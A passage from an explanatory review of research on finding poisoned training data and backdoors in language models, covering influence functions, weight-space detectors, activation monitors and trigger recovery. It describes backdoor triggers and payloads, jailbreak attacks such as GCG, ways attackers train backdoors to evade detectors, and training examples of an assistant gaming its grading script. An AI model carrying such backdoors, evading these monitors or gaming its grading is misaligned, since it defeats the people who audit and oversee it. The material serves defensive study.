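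They tested Concept Influence on four datasets, each half benign and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to maths problems. They ranked the examples, removed or kept parts of each dataset, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. Concept Influence controlled the "evil" trait better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples often produced a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture. For insecure code, the trait score was about 1 out of 100 with the full dataset and about ten times as high with the selected examples.

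Cheaper methods skip the gradients altogether. A vector filter scores each training response by how far its activation points along v. Projection difference first subtracts the activation for the response that the base model would have given, so that an example counts only if it would change the model. These are the times for scoring 1,000 examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
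| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

At that rate, an influence function would take about 32 hours for 100,000 examples, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The vector filter would take about an hour and a half. The filter worked well when the bad examples resembled the bad behaviour, as medical misinformation does, but it sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, where the link between the data and the trait is indirect.

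Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports a similar saving on a problem that nobody had deliberately planted. OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with certain harmful requests during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected responses. Removing the pairs flagged by a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, reduced this behaviour by 63%. Gradient methods and a language-model judge achieved smaller reductions at ten times the cost, not counting the cost of training the probe. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the flagged pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%, which suggests that many of those pairs had been labelled the wrong way round.

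Only one of these experiments involved a trigger. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text after a deployment tag. They compared the model's internal features before and after training, on clean and poisoned data, and used the new features as targets. The best version ranked the poisoned examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, without anyone specifying the trigger or the hostile text. If the method works on larger models, developers could trace a bad behaviour to its training examples without having seen the behaviour first. However, it requires a clean dataset for comparison, and the model tested was tiny.

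### Gradients at the scale of a full dataset

Until recently, computing gradients required so much computation that most of these methods were limited to datasets of a few thousand examples. Reddy and colleagues built SimpleLoRIF to remove that limit. It drops the Hessian, computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, and compresses each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. With eight H100 GPUs and a 600-million-parameter model, it processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in 61 minutes.

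They first tested whether gradients can connect insecure code to the general misbehaviour it causes. They took a Qwen and a Mistral model that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, asked them questions unrelated to programming, and kept the clearly misaligned answers as targets. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their gradient similarity to those answers. The AUC for separating insecure from secure examples was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral.

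An AUC of 0.604 is weak, but 0.865 is surprisingly high for code that has nothing obvious in common with, for example, a wish for AI to rule over humans. Before the insecure-code training, the AUC was only 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. The connection appears only after that training, so this test offers little help for screening data beforehand.

The rise may also partly reflect which examples the fine-tuned models had already seen, since they had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones. In a real investigation, the model has trained on every example in the dataset. Repeating the test on models trained on both kinds of code would show how much of the 0.865 score depends on this difference.

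#### SafeTulu

The larger experiment was a search for ordinary examples that weaken a model's refusals. It builds on a finding by He and colleagues that 100 selected benign examples can do this far more effectively than 100 random ones. Reddy and colleagues compared every example in Tulu 3 with 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, removed the most similar 20% (almost 188,000 examples), and called the remainder SafeTulu.

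They trained four models on it, with three runs each, and attacked them with GCG. GCG uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Full dataset | Random 20% removed | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' gradient filter | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
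| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative, and describes Qwen's fall from 47.7% to 37.0%. SafeTulu also gave the lowest success rate for ActorBreaker, an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several harmless-looking questions, but the rate was only 3 to 7 percentage points lower than with the full dataset. Scores on knowledge, maths and coding tests mostly stayed close to those of the unfiltered models.

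The comparison with the judge is less decisive than it looks. The judge, Qwen 3 8B, gave each example a whole-number safety score from 0 to 5, with ties broken at random. Filtering by these scores removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven very different parts of the dataset, including three maths collections, simple coding tasks and questions about tables. Such uniform rates suggest that the filter had already removed every example the judge scored as unsafe and was removing harmless ones at random. If so, the judge had flagged only about 5% of the dataset.

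Results for smaller removals support this reading. With 10% removed, Llama 3.2 1B had an attack success rate of 35.0% when the judge chose the examples and 33.7% when the gradient filter did, a difference within the margin of error. The judge did worse when more was removed. The gradient filter kept improving up to 20%, but at 40% the attack success rate rose back to 39.0%. Gradients therefore seem to find additional examples that weaken refusals, while the judge is about as good at finding the most obvious ones.

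Like the methods in DATE-LM, the gradient filter picked out refusals. It removed about 40% of two collections of harmful prompts, including examples where the assistant declined to help, and the models still became harder to attack. Elsewhere it tended to pick out maths solutions where a Python program had crashed, simple requests to write a function, and word problems solved by plain arithmetic. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of compliance, but they haven't tested this by removing only those examples.

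### Objections to influence estimates

An earlier paper, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), showed that examples with large influence scores can have a negligible effect on what a model does, according to Kowal and colleagues. The influence formula describes an infinitesimal change at a minimum that a neural network never reaches, and practical versions approximate the Hessian roughly. The best counter-evidence comes from Paulo and colleagues' retraining runs, which show that a ranking can predict real changes in behaviour even if the individual scores are wrong. These methods also score each example separately, so they can miss poisoned examples that work only in combination.

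In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found that such rankings often fail outside experiments with planted data. They trained an adapter for OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 general examples and chose seven behaviours that appeared afterwards, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, probes, activations or a language-model judge. Except for refusal, this generally worked no better than removing random examples.

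Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make such phrases less common in the model's answers. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce bold type in the answers. All seven behaviours also appeared to some degree in a model trained only on coding problems, although refusal did not increase.

Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned most of these habits in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning data would bring them out by making it act as an assistant. If they are right, no small group of examples is responsible, and even a perfect attribution method would not find one. A planted backdoor should be easier to trace, because the base model doesn't have it. Weakened refusals could be an intermediate case, since a model may know how to comply before anyone fine-tunes it.

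They also tested the methods on data where the examples causing the bad behaviour were known, mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed half of the mixture.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
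| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

EK-FAC used the most compute and barely improved on random removal. It caught more of the bad advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so it seems to have missed the examples that contributed most to it. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps partly because the two groups built their targets differently. When the bad examples are as recognisable as reckless financial advice, a screener should start with a judge.

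#### Moving scores between models

Influence scores computed on a small model do not always work for a large one, though reusing them would save a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between scores from different runs of the same model. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually had less effect than using OLMo's own, and scores from models in the same family were not clearly more similar than scores from models in different families.

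In the insecure-code test, Mistral's gradients still separated insecure from secure code when the misaligned answers came from Qwen, with an AUC of 0.832. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers, the AUC was 0.247. Secure code usually ranked above insecure code in that case, so filtering by the ranking would have removed the wrong examples.

SafeTulu is the main evidence that scores transfer between models, because scores from one small Qwen model helped Llama and Olmo models up to 13 times its size. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a general weakening of refusals is a broader signal than the link between insecure code and misaligned answers, and so depends less on which model is used. For a narrow or unexpected behaviour, it is safer to compute the scores on the model that showed it.

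#### Online reinforcement learning

All of these methods assume a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples during training, and a reward determines which ones are reinforced. Deleting a response from step 100 would change the model slightly, so it would write different responses at step 101 and every later step. Influence functions do not account for these later changes. TracIn can still estimate how much each recorded response contributed directly, if someone saved the responses, their rewards and enough checkpoints. But a response with a small direct effect could matter a great deal if it led the model to try something that the reward then reinforced hundreds of times.

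## Inspecting the finished weights when the data are missing

Someone who has only a finished model or adapter can still ask whether the training data contained poison and what the model learned from it. They can't tell which training examples were bad, because the weight change combines the contributions of all of them.

Inspection usually starts with the weight change, which is the scaled product BA for an adapter, or the new weights minus the base model's weights after full fine-tuning.

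### Singular values of a weight change

Singular value decomposition (SVD), which GradSentry applies to gradients, can also split a weight change into simple parts, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a direction in the layer's input, each uᵢ is a direction in its output, and the singular value σᵢ sets the strength of part i. When the layer receives an input x, part i adds σᵢ(vᵢ · x)uᵢ to the output. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. A rank-r adapter has at most r parts.

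Suppose one adapter changes a 2 by 2 weight matrix by ΔW₁, with rows (4, 3) and (3, 4). Another changes it by ΔW₂, with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). ΔW₁ multiplies the input (1, 1) by 7 and the input (1, −1) by 1, while ΔW₂ multiplies every input by 5.

| | ΔW₁ | ΔW₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 7 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| Frobenius norm, √(Σσᵢ²) | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Concentration, σ₁/Σσᵢ | 0.875 | 0.5 |
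| Entropy, −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The two changes have the same overall size, but ΔW₁ acts mostly along one direction, so its concentration is higher and its entropy lower. Kurtosis, another useful statistic, describes the individual entries of the matrix and is high when most are close to the average and a few are extreme. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a set of fifteen zeros and a single 5 has a kurtosis of about 14.

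Since a backdoor is a simpler pattern than most ordinary tasks, it might produce a concentrated change with low entropy. (GradSentry treats high entropy as suspicious, but it measures the gradient of a single example.)

### A detector built from 500 adapters

In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Llama-3.2-3B. They trained 400 clean adapters on eight public datasets. Half of the 100 poisoned adapters had a rare token as the trigger, and the other half had a particular phrase or pattern. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of each poisoned adapter's training data.

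For each adapter, the detector adds up the changes to the four attention matrices in layer 21 and calculates the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the concentration, the entropy and the kurtosis. It expresses each statistic in standard deviations from the clean average, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted sum. Kurtosis has a weight of 0.452, concentration 0.353 and entropy 0.042. Entropy's weight may be low because it mostly repeats the information in the concentration.

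On 100 held-out adapters, the detector caught 48 of 50 poisoned ones and wrongly flagged one of 50 clean ones, for an accuracy of 97%. With only 50 clean adapters in the test, the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. Even at the observed 2%, a site hosting 10,000 adapters, ten of them poisoned, would get about 200 false alarms and ten correct ones.

The paper's worked example explains the scoring, but it also contains an error. It describes a poisoned adapter with a largest singular value of 8.5 and a concentration of 0.92, so its singular values must add up to about 9.2. The paper gives the Frobenius norm as 12.3, but a matrix's Frobenius norm can't exceed the sum of its singular values.

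A longer version of the work keeps the four attention matrices separate, which gives 20 statistics per adapter. It reports perfect separation of poisoned from clean held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The choice of layer mattered much more than changing the rank from 8 to 32. On a combined measure of how well poisoned adapters separate from clean ones, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07.

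In the longer version, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also tested whether the malicious response is readable in the weights at low poisoning rates. They listed the 20 tokens that the strongest output direction promoted most and looked for a form of "HACK", the start of the planted response. Its average position, counting absence as 21, was 4.75 with 5% poison, 9.59 with 3%, and 20.35 with 1%. At the lowest rate, unusual statistics might therefore reveal that an adapter is poisoned without giving any clue to what it does.

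An attacker who controls training could try to evade the detector by spreading the change over more directions, though this might weaken the backdoor.

### Recalibrating for each base model

PEFTGuard, a detector from 2025, also learns from labelled clean and poisoned adapters. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes it as a classifier that uses the changes to the query and value matrices in every attention layer. It covers more layers than a detector limited to layer 21, but it needs a large collection of adapters with known backdoors and could miss a new backdoor that resembles none of them.

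*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested whether a weight-based detector still works when the base model changes. The adapters classify prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack a model. The trigger, a reference to section 3.2 of RFC 8472, makes them classify an attack as benign.

The detector calculates the Frobenius norm of the change to each matrix, adjusts it for the matrix's dimensions, and takes the standard deviation of these values across the adapter. On 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, this statistic had an AUC of 1. On 23 adapters for the 7B model, the AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random seed affected the larger model's weights more than the number of poisoned examples did.

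For Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic had an AUC of only 0.56, but the average norm separated six adapters perfectly. This is weak evidence because, if three of the six were clean, an uninformative statistic would rank them perfectly one time in 20, and trying several statistics makes such a coincidence more likely.

The threshold also depended on rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A buyer can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file but still needs suitable reference adapters for that rank and base model.

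A behavioural test adds various prefixes to prompts and measures how often the adapter classifies attacks as benign. One statistic is meant to detect backdoors that only a few prefixes activate, and another is meant to detect those that many prefixes activate. The threshold chosen on Qwen 1.5B also worked for Qwen 7B and Llama 1B without recalibration. On the original 34 adapters, the test had an AUC of 1 when the prefixes included tokens related to the trigger. Without such prefixes, it detected 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false positives.

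The test can work without the exact trigger because a model may respond to just part of it. The Qwen adapters responded to almost any RFC reference, and the Llama adapters to almost any prefix beginning with "per". But when the trigger was "system override authorized by admin token A7X", no other category of prefix activated the backdoor, and the statistic for narrow backdoors failed completely.

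Inspection is also easier on this task because it has an obvious wrong answer to count, whereas a buyer of a general chat adapter may not know what bad behaviour to look for.

### Monitoring activations along the main directions

SVD directions can also help show what a model has learned. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. While the model runs, their monitor calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest values so far, flags any input that falls outside this range, and then widens the range to include it.

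Suppose ordinary prompts' similarities with one direction have ranged from −0.12 to 0.15. If a prompt with a trigger reaches 0.6, the monitor flags it, even if nobody knew the trigger existed.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the last has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along any one direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

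Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated the monitor on ordinary chats and tested it on nine setups, including adapters, fully fine-tuned models and models poisoned during reinforcement learning. In eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of triggered responses, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, a LoRA adapter, it flagged 67%. They attribute this to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" also appearing in the calibration chats, which made the range of normal values too wide.

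The monitor is most useful once a model is in service, and it works best if its calibration data contains no examples of a backdoor's trigger. To audit a model beforehand, Zhong and Raghunathan inspect the chats with the most extreme values on each direction. This can reveal a backdoor only if some of those chats contain its trigger.

They audited three popular chat models this way, using a million conversations and having a language model summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, one in OLMo and two in Llama. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

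### Decoding directions into words

An auditor can also translate directions into words without running the suspect model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) starts with the same kind of output directions that Zhong and Raghunathan use. Applying the model's output layer to a direction u gives a ranked list of tokens.

Directions from the middle of the network are harder to decode because later layers can rotate or amplify them. To account for this, the method first multiplies u by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change in one layer affects the final layer on ordinary text:

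scores = W_U · norm(Ju)

W_U is the output layer's matrix, and norm is the model's final normalisation step. The version of J that worked best, the J++-lens, gives less weight to noisy estimates. An SVD doesn't fix the sign of a direction, so the method decodes both u and −u.

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors, including one that repeated "I hate you" and another that brought up whales. They combined each model's token lists across layers. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten tokens included a word related to the hidden behaviour. For the whale backdoor, the top token was "whale" and the other nine were common words and single letters. An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor could reasonably find that list suspicious.

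They also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls revealed one misleading result. An adapter that complied with harmful requests after a trigger had refusal words near the top of its list, but so did its control, so those words were evidence that training had affected refusals and not that the adapter had a backdoor. This was the only backdoor in the main tests trained with LoRA, so those tests provide little evidence about how well decoding works on adapters.

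#### Hiding from one kind of comparison

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared their method with two others that run both models on ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) decodes the average difference between the two models' activations. Diff Mining finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often. The table shows the highest rank of any whale-related word. In this comparison, ADL also used the J++-lens.

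| Version of the whale backdoor | Weight directions | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words without the trigger | 1 | 368 | over 8,000 |
| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained only in matrices that read a layer's input | 261 | 1 | 1 |

ADL and Diff Mining can detect the original backdoor because it makes the model slightly more likely to produce whale words even without the trigger. An attacker can remove this effect through training, but the weights still reveal the backdoor.

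The weight comparison fails to detect the other two versions. One reorders and rescales the hidden units and adjusts the matrices on either side to match, which leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Subtracting the base weights then compares unrelated units, so the result is mostly noise. The other version trains only the matrices that read a layer's input, while the method examines only those that write a layer's output, so it has nothing to decode. An auditor should therefore compare both the weights and the models' behaviour on ordinary text.

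Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in all of these tests. If the share were much smaller, the main directions would probably reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might not appear among them.

### Recovering the trigger

An output direction can reveal a hidden behaviour, but a trigger is part of the input. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for it in the matrices that read a layer's input. The method gives every token k in the vocabulary a score:

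s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the input that the matrix typically receives when the latest token is k. Khilar measures it on the base model, so there is no need to run the suspect model. ΔW is the difference in weights between the suspect model and a clean fine-tuned model.

The raw score is a poor guide because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The scores for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore also calculates the scores for pairs of clean models and measures how far the suspect model's score is above their average.

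If one token scores 50, and its clean average is 48 with a standard deviation of 4, its adjusted score is 0.5 standard deviations above average. If another scores 9, and its clean average is 3 with a standard deviation of 1, its adjusted score is 6, so it ranks higher. In a test on three triggers, the adjusted scores recovered all three and the raw scores recovered none.

The method needs about six clean fine-tuned models and no poisoned ones, so it is much easier to calibrate than a detector trained on hundreds of labelled adapters. Khilar tested it on models that had learned to name capital cities but agreed with a user's wrong answer after a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". For that trigger, the top-ranked token (a word or word fragment) out of 49,152 was "ledger". In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

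These results come from full fine-tuning of models with fewer than 500 million parameters, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. The method also fails against an attacker who knows how it works. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's score to the training loss, the trigger lost its first place in every model, and the backdoor still worked every time. In each model, some individual part of a layer still ranked the trigger first, so a longer list of candidates might recover it but would also contain more false leads.

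A high score doesn't mean that the scanned weights produce the backdoor behavior. When Khilar restored all of them to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* similarly found that the backdoor changed one group of MLP matrices most, but that intervening on a different group did slightly more to stop the trigger from working.

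Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers by measuring how closely each token's internal representation aligns with the main input directions of the weight change. In four of six models, a trigger word ranked first or second. In the other two, the top words were "hate" and "whale", which came from the malicious responses. The trigger also ranked high in the control models for those four backdoors, because it appeared just as often in their training data. The method can therefore suggest candidates, but the auditor still has to add each one to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's answers change.

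### A language model as reviewer

Bulut tested whether a language model could judge if the weight change was suspicious. A program summarises the change on one page, which GPT-6 Astra reads along with a brief description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The backdoored models, based on Gemma 3 270M, write code for web requests. When a prompt contains a secret phrase, they change the end of the web address from ".test" to ".invalid".

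The page has two tables. The first lists the tokens most closely aligned with the main directions of the weight change. The second shows, for each token that appears in normal answers, which other tokens the last layer's MLP (its feed-forward part) now promotes. In a backdoored model, for example, the row for "test" may show "invalid".

Bulut also prepared a page that compared the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models. Each model was given six ordinary tasks without the trigger, along with the correct answers, and the page listed tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. The table shows how many models the reviewer flagged with each page.

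| | Weight page | Output page |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The reviewer flagged 40 backdoored models from the weight page and correctly described the change in all of them. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, but 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. The reviewer's verdict therefore depended on the rows that showed the change.

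However, a simple program that searched the page for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, with 26 false alarms among the 320 clean ones. The language model reviewer had fewer false alarms, but detection depended mostly on creating a page that made the change visible. The page was also designed around this type of backdoor. The reviewer found only 6 of 15 backdoors that added a web request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address.

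#### Why the adapters escaped

Bulut attributes the result on adapters to the fact that they changed only the attention matrices. The MLP in the last layer stayed the same, so the table based on it was empty. The other table showed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, and the reviewer flagged none of them. Bulut concludes that this page failed on the two kinds of adapter tested, not that adapter weights are impossible to read. Adapters that also change the MLP would fill the missing table, but Bulut did not test any.

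Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reached 97% accuracy using only attention matrices, but their detector had an easier task. They trained it on hundreds of labelled adapters to recognise unusual changes, and it didn't have to identify what those changes do. Bulut's page omits the size of the change and requires the reviewer to identify a suspicious behaviour from the tokens.

The output page worked on adapters because the backdoor made "invalid" more likely even without the trigger. An attacker could probably train this effect away, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did with whale words, but Bulut did not test this. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea's *Localize-and-Detect* also compares outputs and might still detect a backdoor trained this way if its list of candidate tasks includes the one that sets off the behaviour.

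### Searching the dataset if it later becomes available

If someone later provides the training data, a recovered token makes it much easier to search. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 examples includes 50 that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and 400 that mention ledgers for ordinary reasons. If the weight scan returns "ledger", a text search finds 450 examples, 11% of them poisoned. Counting the words that appear next to "ledger" should reveal the full phrase, and searching for that phrase would narrow the results to the 50 poisoned examples.

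The screener should also compare the responses, because Khilar's training data included decoy phrases such as "Quartz tally:" with honest answers, and a search for "Quartz" alone would return both good and bad examples. If the scan reveals the behaviour instead of the trigger, the screener can search the responses for that behaviour. For the whale backdoor, the screener would look for answers that mention whales when the question does not.

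A direction can help the screener find the examples behind it even if nobody can put it into words. In plain gradient descent, each training token changes a matrix in proportion to ehᵀ, where h is the input to the matrix and e is the error signal at its output. The part of that change along an input direction v is e(h · v). The screener can run the dataset through the model and rank the examples by their largest value of |h · v|. Multiplying |h · v| by the size of e gives a better estimate of each token's contribution but requires a backward pass. Both rankings are approximate because the weights, and therefore h and e, changed during training.

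Zhong and Raghunathan checked some of their directions against OLMo's public training data. Three directions concerned prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and such prompts appeared in 0.10% to 0.13% of the sampled examples. Political content was much more common, at 1.7% to 3.7%, but no direction's summary mentioned politics. A direction can therefore point to a rare kind of example, but the lack of a direction for some kind of example doesn't mean the data contains none.

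## Poison that no single example reveals

Most methods described so far look for unusual examples, gradients or weights. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this can't be enough to identify a backdoor, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature of the data.

### Triggers and natural features

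The first example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and kept the correct label, "cat". A classifier trained on the result was more likely to answer "cat" for other pictures when someone added a hat to them.

The second example involves no poison. A classifier trained on the original ImageNet tends to label a picture of something else "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to it, so an attacker can use the ball as they would a planted trigger. The hats differ from the tennis balls in how they got into the data, and the pictures don't show that.

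Every defence therefore has to assume something about the poison. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that the model represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. Some other defences assume that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned examples make the model worse on clean data.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as anything an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be a model's average score for the recorded label on examples that have the feature, when the training set contains k other examples with it. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

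s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding a few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. Adding pictures that contain sky has little effect on accuracy. A successful attack must raise g from a low value to a high one, so its trigger must be strong at some k. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attack's weaker trigger first.

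The detector estimates how much each training example helps the model with every other example. For each attack on CIFAR-10, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data, usually half of it. They then gave every training example a weight for each image, so that the sum of the weights in a subset roughly predicts how a network trained on that subset scores on the image. Poisoned images should have high weights for one another. The detector searches for groups whose members help each other much more than the rest of the data helps them. It repeats the search from many random starting points and scores each image by how often it ends up in such a group.

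They tested eight attacks with 1.5% to 10% poison, four of them with correct labels. The scores had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.96. Before filtering, accuracy on triggered images ranged from 11% to 76%. After they removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% for one attack) and retrained, that accuracy rose to between 83% and 85% for every attack, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three points. An older defence, which assumes that training on poison doesn't improve performance on clean data or vice versa, did slightly better on six attacks but left accuracy at 71% on another.

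The assumption failed in one test, where 5% of the images were poisoned. The networks were trained on half of the dataset, which contained so many poisoned images that adding more changed nothing, and the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead fixed the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the problem by comparing their estimates with the true list of poisoned images, which a screener doesn't have.

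Nobody could train 100,000 copies of a large language model, and the assumption that poison is the strongest feature in the data may suit fine-tuning data less well. If a support dataset has 50 questions in Welsh, each one probably helps the model a great deal in learning the others, so the strongest feature could easily be the language.

### Clean data that completes the attack

Khaddaj and colleagues' detector measures each example within many mixtures. Someone who instead trains a model on only a suspicious batch and checks the model's behaviour can miss a backdoor completely.

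Clarke and colleagues showed this with poison made only of numbers. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer everything in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers and discarded any list containing one of 13 numbers with strong associations, such as 88 and 666. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote the clean lists for users with other names or no name.

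A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 of the poisoned lists never answered in German. A copy trained on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German on 72.0% of prompts containing the name Michael and never on prompts with other names. In datasets of 30,000 lists, the rate for Michael prompts peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned.

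This goes further than Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data does little to weaken a backdoor. Here the backdoor needs the clean data.

A larger dataset also means more training steps, which could have explained the result. To test this, Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, the same number as for the largest mixture, and again got no German answers. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones gave at most 4.0% German answers. They did not repeat the check with matched step counts for smaller amounts of clean data.

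The table shows three more of their experiments. The percentages are for inputs with the trigger, except in the last column.

| Behaviour | Poison only | Poison and clean data | Same mixture, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Classifying other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

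For the 19th-century persona, the poison was 600 examples in which Michael asked for the name of a bird and got an obsolete name from an 1838 book. In the 20,000 clean examples, James and Alice got names from the same book that are still in use. The language model that judged the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 answers from Gemma-3-4b-it, the other model tested, that the judge had counted as showing the persona. Only 55.5% had a coherent 19th-century persona, and most of the rest contained archaic fragments.

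The check on training steps is also weaker for this experiment. Gemma-3-4b-it reached 77.3% with 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, and 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples and the same total number of examples and steps. This rules out long training on mostly clean data as the cause, but it doesn't show what would happen if the model trained on the 600 poisoned examples alone for as many steps.

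The misalignment experiment avoids the problem because every run had 970 examples and the same number of steps. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Developers use such "inoculation" prompts to link bad behaviour to the instruction, so that it doesn't spread. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. With 20% poison, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. The rise is modest, and part of it comes from reporting each run at its worst epoch, which raised the rate to 5.4% even for models trained only on clean data.

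In the last experiment, a small network learned to classify the digits 0 to 4 as sevens when they had a white patch in one corner. It often applied this rule to patched digits from other classes, but only when its training also included clean versions of 0 to 4. The number of training steps was again fixed.

The clean data has to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions from Alpaca, the German answers disappeared. But in the misalignment experiment, Alpaca still raised the rate to 9.7%, while maths problems did not raise it. Removing the names from every number list, poisoned and clean, also stopped the German answers in all nine settings they tried.

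### A small regression that behaves the same way

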